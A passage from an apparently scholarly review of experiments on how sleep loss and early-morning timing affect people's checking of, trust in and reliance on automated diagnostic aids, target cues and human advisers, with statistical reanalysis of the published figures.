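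The paper does not report checking separately by session order, but its averages allow a rough reconstruction. Of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day, seven viewed an average of 75.5% of the needed readings and nine viewed an average of 94.9%, which gives about 87% for the whole group. Since all 32 students averaged 92% by day, the other 16, who had their day session first, must have averaged about 97%. At night the overall average was 97%, and nobody can view more than 100%, so each half must have averaged at least 94%.

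| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Day session first | about 97% (rested) | at least 94% (after a night awake) |
| Night session first | at least 94% (after a night awake) | about 87% (rested) |

On these figures, rested students who were new to the aid checked it about as thoroughly as tired students did. The lower daytime average came almost entirely from rested students who already knew the aid. It is therefore more accurate to say that only rested students checked less once they were used to the aid. Saying that a night awake made people check more would be misleading.

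In the reconstruction, the students who had their night session first viewed at least 94% of the needed readings that night, so they evidently understood that they were supposed to check. They could still have forgotten the warning by the following week. But their error rate of 44% is almost identical to the 43% in the first daytime experiment, where students had learned to use the aid while rested, so it can be explained without assuming that they learned the warning poorly.

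The low error rate at night is harder to separate from session order. Those 16 students had learned to use the aid by day, practised with it for a whole session while rested, and then had a week to absorb what they had learned. No group saw its first wrong diagnosis at night without that preparation. The experimenters could have shown the wrong diagnosis to some students in the first session, but that would have split the 32 students into four groups of eight and affected how half of them used the aid in the second session. Testing each person only once, either rested or tired, would avoid the problem but require many more people.

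### The warning and the alarm

Every student received the same warning to check, so the warning alone cannot explain why they behaved differently by day and at night. Students in the daytime experiments had also been told that the aid could fail, and many of them still followed it, so a warning does not guarantee care. But it may have determined where tired students put their limited effort. They had learned an hour or a week earlier that checking was part of the job, and Hockey's model predicts that people protect what they see as part of the job. An operator who has worked with a reliable aid for two years and only vaguely remembers the warning might save effort on checking.

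The alarm also made it easier for the students to keep checking. It signaled every fault, including the one AFIRA misdiagnosed, so they never had to notice a problem themselves. The experiment could therefore produce commission errors but no omission errors.

The 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues gives reason to treat the two separately. In it, 23 rested students worked through 14 faults, and AFIRA displayed nothing for two of the faults. Some of the students had met faults like these in training, while the others had only heard that the aid might fail. When AFIRA first displayed nothing, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The students who had experienced failures also looked at the readings more often while nothing seemed wrong, 19.1 times a minute compared with 14.4.

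The experience did not make them more careful about diagnoses. Both groups viewed about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and both followed the wrong one about equally often. Students who followed it had watched the system between alarms as closely as those who rejected it. Checking what an aid displays and watching for what it fails to display are evidently separate habits.

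Sleep loss may affect routine monitoring differently from checking after an alarm. In Sauer's experiment, participants who had been awake all night looked at the cabin readings less often. The tired students in Berlin checked thoroughly after an alarm alerted them to a fault, but they might have missed a leak that set off no alarm.

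## The same simulation at five in the morning without enforced wakefulness

The Berlin students had been awake for more than 20 hours and were also near the low point of the body clock, and either factor could have made them more careful. Clegg and colleagues tried to isolate the body clock. They tested 49 students on the same simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. and did not keep anyone awake. The 5 a.m. group looked at the system more often, much as the Berlin students had. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, both groups did badly, and the 5 a.m. group did not do reliably better.

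The experiment was part of a NASA project on how tired astronauts would cope if automation failed during a long mission. *Effects of sleep restriction, sleep inertia, and overload on complex cognitive performance* (Wickens, Laux and colleagues, 2014) had pointed out a lack of research on poor sleep combined with the sudden extra work that such a failure brings.

### What a 5 a.m. start separates

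All the students trained around midday and came back two or three days later for two sessions 12 hours apart, one at 5 a.m. and the other at 5 p.m. They used the life-support simulation in one session and did a multi-task test in the other.

Each student therefore used the life-support simulation only once after training, and all of them received the aid's wrong diagnosis at the same point. This avoids the session-order problem that complicated the Berlin result.

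Five in the morning falls within the "window of circadian low", which the Flight Safety Foundation (1999) gives as 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. for people who normally sleep at night. A student who had slept until four would have been awake for only an hour, far less than someone tested at 5 p.m., so the early group should have been less tired if time awake were all that mattered.

That reasoning assumes that the students slept, but Clegg and colleagues report no sleep diary, sleepiness rating or reaction-time test. A student rising at four would have had to fall asleep at eight the previous evening to get eight hours. Most probably slept less than usual, and some may not have gone to bed at all.

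The early start combines causes of fatigue that a computer model from the same project treats separately. *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, by Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, lists them as a long time awake, short sleep, the body clock and sleep inertia. In the model, performance is 35% below normal on waking, recovers half of that loss in 15 minutes and the rest in 30. Students who had travelled to the laboratory and completed two blocks of work should have been past sleep inertia before the aid failed, but the effect of a short night would have remained.

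The 5 p.m. group is also an imperfect comparison. Students whose first session was at 5 a.m. returned for their second that afternoon. Because Clegg and colleagues balanced the order, roughly half of the 5 p.m. group must have had an early start too. These students were tested at a better time of day, but after the same kind of short night as the early group. This would tend to make the groups more alike and could have hidden part of any difference between them.

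### Watching before the alarm

The students worked through four blocks on the simulation. In the first two, AFIRA, the decision aid, diagnosed the faults correctly. In the third, the first fault occurred after ten minutes, and AFIRA misdiagnosed it and gave wrong instructions for managing it. In the fourth, a fault occurred after one minute and the students had no aid. A master alarm announced every fault. During training, the experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that checking its diagnoses was important.

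Clegg and colleagues first counted how many times a minute students checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels before each fault. The early group checked more often overall (F(1,41) = 4.50, p ≈ 0.04), with a clear difference in the ten minutes before the aid's first failure (d = 0.67). The students could not have known that the aid was about to be wrong, so this difference was in how they watched a system that seemed to be working. Before the fault in the fourth block, the groups no longer differed reliably.

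Clegg and colleagues treat this as a replication of the Berlin finding, but the Berlin figure covers only readings that students opened after an alarm to check a specific diagnosis. The 5 a.m. figure covers routine watching before any alarm, which the Berlin team did not report.

For routine watching, Sauer's experiment is the more relevant comparison, and its results conflict with these. His participants looked at the cabin readings less often after a night awake, whereas these students looked more often at 5 a.m. The severity of fatigue might explain the difference. Actively inspecting a system may make watching it more bearable, but it takes energy that someone may still have after five hours of sleep but not after a night without any. However, both effects only just reached statistical significance, and one of them could easily be a chance result.

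### Checking and accuracy when the aid was wrong

The early group took its first diagnostic action an average of 6.71 seconds after the alarm turned red, and the afternoon group took 6.79 seconds. The alarm and the aid's message appeared together, which probably made a fault hard to miss even for a drowsy student.

Clegg and colleagues also counted how many of the five checking steps each student completed before ordering a first repair, which is the measure closest to verification in the Berlin sense. The groups completed similar numbers of steps when the aid was right. The early group completed more steps when the aid was wrong than when it was right (t(24) = 2.45, p < .05), while the afternoon group completed the same number in both cases (t(21) = 0.00).

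A reliable change in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differed. The test of that difference, across all three kinds of fault, fell short of significance (p = .08). A rough direct comparison of the two changes, using the published figures and assuming the changes varied equally from student to student, gives a t of about 1.7 and a p of about 0.10. The result is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence for more frequent watching.

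The early group took the extra steps before ordering any repair, so the students were not reacting to a failed one. They took these steps only when the diagnosis was wrong. If the effect is real, it suggests that some had noticed a reading that did not fit.

It did not lead them to the right repair. Clegg and colleagues scored accuracy as correct repairs divided by all the repairs a student ordered. The table gives the averages for both groups together.

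| Fault | Repairs correct | Time oxygen or nitrogen was out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 89% | 84.9 seconds |
| Aid wrong | 17% | 177.4 seconds |
| No aid | 66% | 130.2 seconds |

Time of day had no reliable effect on either measure. Clegg and colleagues write that closer monitoring helped the early group diagnose the first failure. The results support this claim at most for how thoroughly the students checked, since they were not reliably more accurate and did not bring the system back into range any sooner.

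The 17% is an average score, not the share of students who got the answer right. A student who ordered only the correct repair scored 100%, one who ordered a wrong repair and then the correct one scored 50%, and one who never found the correct repair scored zero. At most about one student in six could therefore have ordered only the correct repair, and the proportion was lower if any students recovered on a second attempt.

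### How much of the failure was due to the wrong advice

The students could diagnose faults on their own, since two-thirds of their repairs were correct when they had no aid. That suggests the wrong advice caused most of their earlier errors. But the fault without an aid always came last, after the students had seen the aid fail, and they checked far more thoroughly before repairing it. They may have done better because they had become wary.

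*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports a related experiment by the same team. The experiment avoided the problem of order by comparing wrong advice with missing advice in separate groups, and it did not vary sleep or time of day. Two groups used an aid that was right on several trials in a row. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other group none. A third group worked without an aid throughout.

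When the aid was right, its users were faster and more accurate than the unaided group and reported a lower workload. Both kinds of failure reversed these gains. Losing the aid mainly slowed people down and reduced their accuracy a little, while wrong advice reduced it much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of losing the aid to complacency and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias, and they recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is low.

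People therefore perform poorly in this kind of task when the aid gives a wrong diagnosis, even if no one has disturbed their sleep. Fatigue is not needed to explain the poor accuracy at 5 a.m., particularly since the afternoon group did no better.

Urging people to pay attention may not help much either. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, varied their instructions to make some participants feel more engaged and accountable than others. The aid's first failure impaired diagnosis considerably, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. If a deliberate attempt to make people attentive has such a small effect, the modest extra checking at 5 a.m. is unlikely to have a large one.

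### Why the results differ from Berlin

In both experiments, the students tested in the early morning looked at more information. Only in Berlin did they also make fewer errors.

| | Berlin experiment | 5 a.m. experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 32, each tested by day and at night | 49, each tested once |
| Time awake at start of early session | 20 hours | not reported |
| Training | 4 hours, then a 45-minute test | 30–40 minutes, then 5 minutes' practice |
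| Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | 36 | at least 3 |
| Checking after the alarm | 97% of needed readings at night, 92% by day | more steps for the wrong diagnosis at 5 a.m. only (difference between groups not significant) |
| Outcome with the wrong diagnosis | followed by 1 of 16 at night, 7 of 16 by day | 17% of repairs correct, no reliable difference between groups |

Limited training is the most likely reason for the low accuracy in the 5 a.m. experiment. The Berlin students had learned to diagnose faults by hand and seldom got one wrong. The students in the 5 a.m. experiment worked through a slide presentation and then practised on a single fault, which the aid diagnosed for them. An operator who checks a diagnosis and finds it wrong still has to work out which fault would produce the readings. A student with so little practice could suspect that the aid was wrong but be unable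 to find the right diagnosis.

Length of exposure is a poor explanation. The usual worry is that people grow complacent after a long run of correct advice, but the Berlin students had a much longer run and did better.

The Berlin students were almost certainly more tired at night, and perhaps people guard against errors only when they feel badly impaired. Because performance barely declined at 5 a.m., Clegg and colleagues infer that those sessions were a weaker stressor than they had expected. Dijk's forced-desynchrony data support this, since people tested at six in the morning did fairly well if they had not been awake long. But a difference in fatigue cannot explain why the afternoon group did so much worse than the rested students in Berlin, more than half of whom rejected the wrong diagnosis.

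The two teams also scored students differently. The Berlin team recorded whether a student followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, while Clegg and colleagues recorded whether the repairs were correct. A student who rejected the aid's diagnosis but then chose another wrong repair therefore failed under Clegg's scoring, but would not have made a commission error under Berlin's. The early group may therefore have followed the aid less often than the afternoon group without scoring any higher. Average accuracy was also as low as 17%, which left little room for one group to score worse than the other.

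The 5 a.m. experiment gives some evidence that people look more at a low point in the body clock, even when they have not been awake long. It did not show that looking more protects them from a wrong diagnosis, but the training was so brief that the experiment was a poor test of this.

### The missed red light

For the multi-task test, 47 of the students used NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which gives no advice. It puts four jobs on one screen: continuous tracking, managing fuel when pumps fail, answering radio messages, and watching a panel of lights and gauges. Students could act on only one job at a time. They did three ten-minute runs, with tracking that was easy, difficult or a mixture of the two.

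Three of the jobs held up at 5 a.m. The students tested then tracked as well as those tested at 5 p.m., answered messages as quickly and about as accurately, and managed the fuel slightly better, though that difference was not reliable. They also switched between jobs about as often.

The students' performance fell only on the panel, where they had ten seconds to respond when a red light came on, a green light went off or a gauge stuck. They caught 85% of the red lights at 5 p.m. and 64% at 5 a.m., and this drop appeared only when the tracking was difficult. People in an earlier study had rated watching the panel as boring and unimportant.

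Hockey's model predicts this pattern, in which performance drops on the task people care least about when the other tasks are most demanding. The evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests, because three kinds of event in three kinds of run allow nine comparisons. The one that stood out had a p-value of about 0.015, which is not very surprising for the lowest of nine.

In the life-support simulation, by contrast, students tested at 5 a.m. responded to a red alarm as fast as those tested at 5 p.m. The alarm signaled a fault in their main task, and the aid's message appeared with it. An operator in the early morning may check a diagnosis carefully after an alarm and still miss a warning light for a minor task.

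## Detection errors and trust in search tasks after a night awake

In the fault simulations, an alarm came on whenever something went wrong. People who search images for weapons or other threats get no alarm, and can overlook a threat as easily as the students at 5 a.m. overlooked a red light. An aid can mark possible threats, but it will sometimes mark a harmless object or leave a real threat unmarked.

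Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, gave an automatic target-cuing aid to naval personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours. The participants found about as many targets after the night as before it, and there was no sign that they accepted more of the aid's wrong cues. They said they trusted the aid less, but by then they had also used it three times, so tiredness may not have been the reason.

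### Searching without an aid

Basner and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of night work, sleep loss and time on task*, measured how sleep loss affects searching without an automated aid. Their 24 volunteers, none of them professional screeners, searched simulated X-ray images of luggage in sets of 200 bags. A quarter of the bags contained a gun or a knife. They did the task every two hours over five days, including 35 hours awake that covered a night's work and the next day's work.

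A searcher can miss a threat or raise a false alarm over a harmless bag. Researchers need to count both errors, because someone who called every bag dangerous would never miss a threat. The hit rate is the share of threats found, and the false-alarm rate is normally the share of harmless items called dangerous. A score called A′ ("A-prime") combines the two rates, and is 1 for a perfect searcher and 0.5 for someone whose two rates are equal.

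During the night, the volunteers raised more false alarms and their A′ fell (p < 0.001 for both). The next day, still without sleep, they also found fewer of the guns and knives (p = 0.008). Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024), summarizing this experiment in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, add that at night the volunteers responded faster and missed no more threats than on a regular shift.

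With practice over the five days, the volunteers' hit rate and false-alarm rate both rose, and they responded faster. Some of the extra false alarms at night may therefore reflect a growing readiness to call a bag dangerous rather than a lack of sleep. The drop in hits the following day went against the trend, so it is the clearer sign of harm from sleep loss.

Professionals show a milder version of the same pattern. Riz à Porta and colleagues analysed about four million responses by 1,437 security officers at a European airport, where the screening system inserted test images of threats among the images of real luggage. The officers raised slightly more false alarms on night and early-morning shifts than on standard morning shifts, but the share of test threats they detected did not differ significantly. The researchers had not kept the officers awake before their shifts, and the officers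 often worked two or three similar shifts in a row, which gave them some chance to adapt.

Tired people may also look at each item more briefly. In *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment Associated with Transition onto the First Night of Work Impairs Visual Selective Attention* (2007), a laboratory study of simulated night shifts, participants spent less time on each item at night than by day, but took longer to respond and made more errors. In the harder version of the task, accuracy fell most on the first night.

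Someone who inspects objects briefly and raises more false alarms seems likely to accept a wrong cue, which draws attention to a harmless object and marks it as a threat. If the results from unaided searches also hold for aided ones, misuse of the aid should rise after a night awake.

### Sonar search with an imperfect cue

Smith and colleagues analyzed data from 36 people on active duty who had trained for the real version of the task. They excluded five others because they could not confirm that those people had stayed awake. Participants scrolled through sonar scans of the ocean floor, looking for objects that resembled real undersea threats. Each scan contained ten targets, including five of a "primary" type that participants had to prioritize. When they found a target, they drew a box around it, chose its type from a menu and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

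The aid drew a dashed circle around anything it classified as a primary target, and participants clicked to accept or reject each circle. The aid circled some harmless objects and missed some targets. Smith and colleagues could not publish its error rates for security reasons, but they kept its behaviour the same in every session.

The sessions began at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, and participants had up to three hours for each. Half the participants worked without the cue in the first session, and the other half worked without it in the second. Each participant had the cue in their other three sessions. On average, participants rated their sleepiness at 4 out of 9 before the first session and 8 before the last.

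The table gives the averages for sessions with the cue. The "rested" column combines the people who used the cue at 7 a.m. on the first day with those who used it at 6 p.m.

| Measure | Rested | Half past midnight | 7 a.m. after a night awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary targets found (hit rate) | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong cues accepted (misuse) | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected (disuse) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
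| False-alarm rate | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Time to finish | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Confidence in false alarms (1–5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the cue (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

The hit rate barely changed. The 36 participants had five primary targets each, or 180 per condition, and found about 143 when rested, 145 after midnight and 141 the next morning.

The experiment cannot show whether the cue protected participants' performance, because nobody searched at night without it. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are the more likely explanation, citing their earlier experiment in which trained operators kept up their performance through a night awake with no cue. The results from rested participants support this explanation, since they found 78.7% of the targets without the cue and it made no measurable difference.

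Omission errors could increase without a noticeable change in the overall hit rate. If the cue circled four of the five primary targets, and tired participants found 60% of the uncircled targets instead of 80%, the overall hit rate would drop by only four percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect. The paper does not report separate hit rates for circled and uncircled targets.

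The 82% false-alarm rate can make participants seem less accurate than they were. Smith and colleagues used the usual formula, dividing false alarms by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections, but they counted a correct rejection only when a participant correctly identified a target of another type or rejected a wrong cue. They did not count the sea floor that participants rightly left unmarked. Someone who marked 16 harmless objects and earned four correct rejections would have a false-alarm rate of 80%, however many rocks they had ignored.

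This figure is therefore not comparable with the false-alarm rate for luggage. It is also used to calculate A′, which stayed at about 0.6 in every session. That is close to the score for guessing, even though participants found most of the targets. The stable A′ is weak evidence that tiredness did not impair their judgement.

### How often people accepted the cue's mistakes

Smith and colleagues defined misuse and disuse as percentages of the cues that each participant saw:

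misuse = wrong cues accepted ÷ wrong cues seen

disuse = 100% − (correct cues accepted ÷ correct cues seen)

Suppose the aid circles ten harmless objects and four real targets. If an operator accepts two of the harmless objects, her misuse is 20%. If she rejects one of the real targets, her disuse is 25%. Accepting everything would give 100% misuse and zero disuse, and rejecting everything would give the reverse. A general shift towards accepting cues would therefore raise misuse and lower disuse.

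No such shift appeared. Both averages were a little lower in the two night sessions than when participants were rested, so if anything they judged the cues slightly better at night.

Smith and colleagues tested these changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For disuse, the data were 9.67 times as likely under no change between sessions as under a change. With even prior odds, this gives about a 91% probability of no change. That is reasonable support for stable disuse, but the measure is crude. There were only five primary targets, so a participant saw at most five correct cues per session, and rejecting one more raised that person's disuse by at least 20 percentage points.

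For misuse, the Bayes factor was 1.01 in favour of a change, so the data were almost equally probable whether or not misuse changed. This is not meaningful evidence for or against a change, although Smith and colleagues write that misuse did not differ across sessions. If the fall from 26.8% to 21.2% is real, participants accepted about a fifth fewer of the cue's mistakes, which is a worthwhile improvement.

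The paper reports standard deviations for misuse of between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points, but these cannot be right as printed, so they do not help interpret the result. If people had differed so little from one another, a change of more than five points would have been overwhelming evidence, yet the evidence was inconclusive.

A drop in misuse at night would agree with the Berlin experiment, in which only one tired student followed the wrong diagnosis. But the sonar figures suggest that practice may have mattered more than fatigue:

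| Session with the cue | Misuse | False-alarm rate | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m., first day (half the participants) | 30.9% | 87.1% | 112 minutes |
| 6 p.m. (the other half) | 22.7% | 77.1% | 94 minutes |
| Half past midnight | 21.2% | 72.7% | 84 minutes |
| 7 a.m., second day | 23.1% | 72.7% | 73 minutes |

The people who used the cue at 6 p.m. were rested, but they had already done the search task once that morning without it. Their misuse was about the same as everyone's at midnight and the next morning. Most of the difference is therefore between people who were new to the task and people who had done it before. (This comparison between the first two sessions is itself inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.15 in favour of no difference.)

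The participants also became faster as the night went on, whereas the tired students in Berlin took longer over each diagnosis. Practice explains at least part of the speedup too. Participants who worked without the cue at 7 a.m. on the first day took 105 minutes, and those who worked without it at 6 p.m. took 73. Smith and colleagues suggest that participants may also have been keener to finish, which is plausible for the last session because they could go home afterwards.

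A shorter session could mean that participants checked cues less carefully. Checking a cue in this task requires looking closely at the circled object, perhaps zooming in or measuring it, and the paper does not report how long participants spent doing this. The only evidence of whether checking worked is their decisions to accept or reject cues, and those decisions do not support the prediction that tired people would accept more wrong cues.

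### Growing confidence in false alarms

Participants' average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.11 when rested to 2.46 after the night awake, while their confidence in hits stayed at about 3.6. The evidence for the rise is moderate, with a Bayes factor of 3.21.

Smith and colleagues also calculated how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This score is the probability that the participant was more confident in a randomly chosen hit than in a randomly chosen false alarm, with ties counting as half. It fell from 0.75 to 0.70 (Bayes factor 4.95). The change is small, but it matters in the real task because the navy uses operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to inspect or neutralise an object.

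Smith and colleagues attribute the change to fatigue, citing earlier findings that tired people grow overconfident. Practice could also explain it. The false-alarm rate fell over the same sessions, and participants may have stopped marking the objects they were least sure about as they gained experience. The remaining false alarms would then be the more convincing ones, so average confidence in them would rise even if each person judged every object as before. To separate the effects of fatigue and practice, researchers would need to compare confidence in the same harmless objects across sessions, or have a rested group repeat the task as often as the tired group did.

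### Did fatigue lower trust?

After every session with the cue, participants rated 12 statements about it from 1 to 7. Smith and colleagues averaged the ratings for six statements into a trust score, on topics such as the cue's dependability and the participant's confidence in it. Another five, on topics such as deceptiveness and suspicion, made up a separate distrust score. The remaining statement was about familiarity.

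Trust was below the middle of the scale from the start, understandably, because the cue had not helped anyone find more targets. It then fell from 3.40 to 2.91 by the last session, with strong evidence for the drop (Bayes factor 25). Evidence for the smaller drop between the rested session and midnight was inconclusive. Distrust did not change, which is evidence against exhaustion making people rate everything more negatively, since distrust should then have risen too.

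The experiment cannot show that fatigue caused the fall in trust, because participants' experience with the cue increased along with their time awake. All the midnight ratings came from participants using the cue for the second time, and all the ratings the next morning came from participants using it for the third.

Experience with the aid alone could well have lowered trust. Participants saw more harmless objects circled with each session, and Smith and colleagues had noted beforehand that repeated use of an imperfect cue might reduce trust. In the Berlin team's daytime experiments, a single wrong diagnosis sharply lowered rested students' trust.

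Smith and colleagues reply that participants' ratings of their familiarity with the cue stayed level across the sessions. They argue that these ratings should have risen if repeated use had been changing participants' opinion of the cue.

This defence is weak because familiarity was a single item on the questionnaire, and a dashed circle with two buttons is so simple that people may have felt they knew it after one session. They could still have been learning how often it was wrong. Smith and colleagues also found that familiarity did not group with either the trust items or the distrust items. If familiarity and trust are separate, a steady familiarity rating does little to explain why trust fell. Smith and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion than in their discussion, claiming only that trust decreased with "fatigue and/or use".

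A rested group that used the cue three times would have shown whether sleep loss or experience with the cue affected trust. Having some participants complete the night session without the cue would have partly answered the same question. By the final morning, they would have been awake as long as the others but had less experience with the cue, so a difference in trust would have pointed to experience. The researchers did not do this because the operators were available only during a limited training period.

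Whatever the cause of the lower trust, people did not reject more of the correct cues. Skitka's students similarly underestimated their aid but still followed most of its wrong directives. The sonar operators had less reason to act on a general opinion of the cue, because they could judge each circled object themselves. A drop in stated trust after a night awake is therefore a poor basis for predicting that operators will stop using an aid.

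### A hospital trial and an Army study

*Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors*, a trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, had a design that could have separated the effects of fatigue from those of experience. It recruited 22 healthy adults aged 18 to 40 with engineering or programming experience, who carried out simulated missions with robots. Its stated aims were to test automation that adapts to a sleep-deprived operator and to study how trust relates to the appropriate use of such automation.

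The plan was to test each participant once on the first day, four times during sleep deprivation on the second and third days, and once more on the fourth day. If participants slept before the last test, they would be less tired but more experienced, so a recovery in trust would suggest that fatigue had lowered it, while continued low trust would point to experience as the cause.

The trial finished in May 2018. Neither the hospital's registry entry nor a later copy under the name of Mass General Brigham gives results. The listed outcomes are the time participants took, the number of tasks they completed and the resources they used. Trust appears in the title, but the registry lists no measure of it, so even full results might not show whether sleep loss changed trust.

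Researchers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory wanted a reliable way to make operators trust one aid more than another before studying how fatigue affects trust. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) gave 22 drone operators a one-hour simulated mission. When the aid signalled that it had found an armoured personnel carrier, the operator had to check the location and report whether the vehicle was there. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the other half.

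The difference in accuracy did not produce the intended difference in trust. Scores on two standard questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.77 and p = 0.82), though operators with the better aid agreed more strongly with two individual statements, one about the aid's consistency and one about believing it over themselves when uncertain. The researchers had planned for a large effect and 34 participants, but the pandemic cut recruitment short and the effect they found was very small. They recommended changing the method before using it again.

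These operators were tired from a duty day, not from imposed sleep deprivation. They had started work at 5:30 a.m. and came to the laboratory at about 6 p.m. The researchers tried to recruit some operators on their day off as a rested comparison group, but no one volunteered.

In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues sorted the operators into three groups by how tired they said they felt after the mission. The gap in trust between the accurate and the less accurate aid was 0.41 points in the least tired group, 1.38 in the middle group and 5.02 in the most tired group. They conclude that tired operators paid more attention to how accurate the aid was, and connect this with the Berlin finding that sleep-deprived students were more careful.

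The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Twenty-two people divided between two aids and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average, so one or two unusual ratings could create a gap of five points. The operators also rated their fatigue after using the aid, and a frustrating hour with a poor aid might have tired them. The pattern is still compatible with the sonar experiment, where trust in a cue fell after it had brought no measurable benefit. If tired people become more sensitive to an aid's quality, a night awake should raise their trust in a good aid and lower it in a bad one. Smith and colleagues tested only one cue, so their results cannot show whether that happens.

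The Army researchers planned their study as a precursor to one on fatigue. The fatigue study would need a version of the aid that reliably changes trust, control over the operators' sleep, and a report of what operators do with the aid. In the first study, the researchers recorded operators' use of the aid on video and screen capture, but their published results cover only the ratings, so they cannot show whether the most tired operators checked its alerts more or less often.

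## Evidence that sleep-deprived people rely more on advice

The best evidence that sleep loss makes people rely more on advice comes from a study that used human advisers. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016), Häusser, Leder and colleagues found that students who had been awake for 24 hours moved their answers further towards an adviser's than rested students did. They describe it as the first study of whether sleep deprivation affects advice taking. None of the experiments with automated aids showed tired people accepting more of the aid's mistakes.

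### Guessing distances between cities

Häusser and colleagues randomly assigned 96 undergraduates, three times as many as in the Berlin experiment, to a night awake or a night of normal sleep. They tested each person once, so session order could not affect the result.

The 46 sleepless students got up at 8 a.m. and came to the laboratory at midnight, where assistants kept them awake without caffeine. They began the task at 8 a.m., close to the hour at which performance bottoms out in a sleepless night. The 50 rested students got up at 8 a.m. and began at 10. Most of them had not slept especially long. The average was 6.6 hours and the range was 4.7 to 9.1. Even so, they rated their mental fatigue at 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 4.33 for the sleepless group. (The sleepless students also earned €80 instead of €20, but nobody earned more for accurate answers.)

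Each student estimated the flight distance between 30 pairs of European cities. After each first estimate, the computer showed an adviser's estimate, and the student then gave a final one. There was no time limit.

The experimenters told the students that 100 people had done the task earlier, and that a random draw would pick two of them as advisers. In fact the draw always produced the people ranked 52nd and 7th for accuracy. The 52nd-ranked adviser's estimates were off by 55% on average, and the 7th-ranked adviser's by 16%. Each gave advice on 15 pairs of cities, and the students always knew which adviser they were hearing from.

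### How much weight the students gave the advice

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from the first estimate, as a share of the distance to the adviser's estimate:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a student first guesses that Paris and Amsterdam are 400 km apart, the adviser's figure is 500 km, and the student settles on 450 km. The student moved 50 km out of a possible 100, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the student ignores the advice and 1 if the student adopts it fully. About 8% of the weights were above 1, and Häusser and colleagues set these to 1.

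Averaged over both advisers, the weight was 43% after a night awake and 34% after normal sleep (p = 0.002).

| Adviser | Rested | 24 hours awake | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 52nd | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) |
| Ranked 7th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

Sleep-deprived people clearly relied more on the mediocre adviser (p < 0.001), but the increase for the good adviser was not significant (p = 0.124). The interval for the good adviser also includes an increase of 0.12, so sleep loss may affect the use of good advice too.

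Häusser and colleagues found a significant difference between the two increases (p = 0.0097). But their statistical model allowed students to differ only in how much they used advice in general, not in how sharply they distinguished between the advisers. Leaving out that variation tends to make such a p-value too small.

The sleep-deprived students could still tell good advice from bad. They knew how the advisers ranked and gave the better adviser much more weight. Häusser and colleagues suggest that the students may have deliberately decided to rely more on other people.

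### Whether the extra reliance helped

Häusser and colleagues measured error as the percentage by which an estimate missed the true distance. For example, a guess of 400 km for the 429 km from Paris to Amsterdam is off by 7%. Before receiving advice, the sleepless students were off by 51.7% on average and the rested students by 45.5%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.074).

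The paper does not list the error before and after advice for each adviser, but its averages are enough to work out the missing figures:

| Adviser and group | Error before advice | Error after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 7th, rested | 43.5% | 23.6% |
| Ranked 7th, 24 hours awake | 49.9% | 23.0% |
| Ranked 52nd, rested | 47.5% | 39.3% |
| Ranked 52nd, 24 hours awake | 53.6% | 48.9% |

With the good adviser, the sleep-deprived students caught up with the rested students. Their error fell by 26.9 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for the rested students (p = 0.032). Part of this difference arose because the sleep-deprived students started with larger errors. If they had removed the same share of their error as the rested students did, it would have fallen by about 23 points. The remaining four or so of the seven extra points probably came mostly from giving the advice more weight.

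An exploratory analysis by Häusser and colleagues supports this interpretation. Across both advisers, the sleep-deprived students' heavier use of advice accounted for a reduction of about two points in their average error (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 4.19).

After advice from the mediocre adviser, the sleep-deprived students' error fell by 4.7 points and the rested students' by 8.3, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.138). The sleep-deprived students' error was about six points higher than the rested students' before the advice and nearly ten points higher after it.

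That is a strange result, because giving the mediocre adviser more weight should have helped. If people's errors are independent of the adviser's, and both are as likely to guess too high as too low, the most accurate compromise gives the advice this weight:

best weight = (own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (adviser's error)²]

Given the errors in the table, the best weight is about 0.9 for the good adviser and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the mediocre one. Both groups gave both advisers too little weight, as people usually do in such experiments, but the sleep-deprived students came closer to the best weights. They should therefore have gained more from the mediocre adviser than the rested students did, but they apparently gained less.

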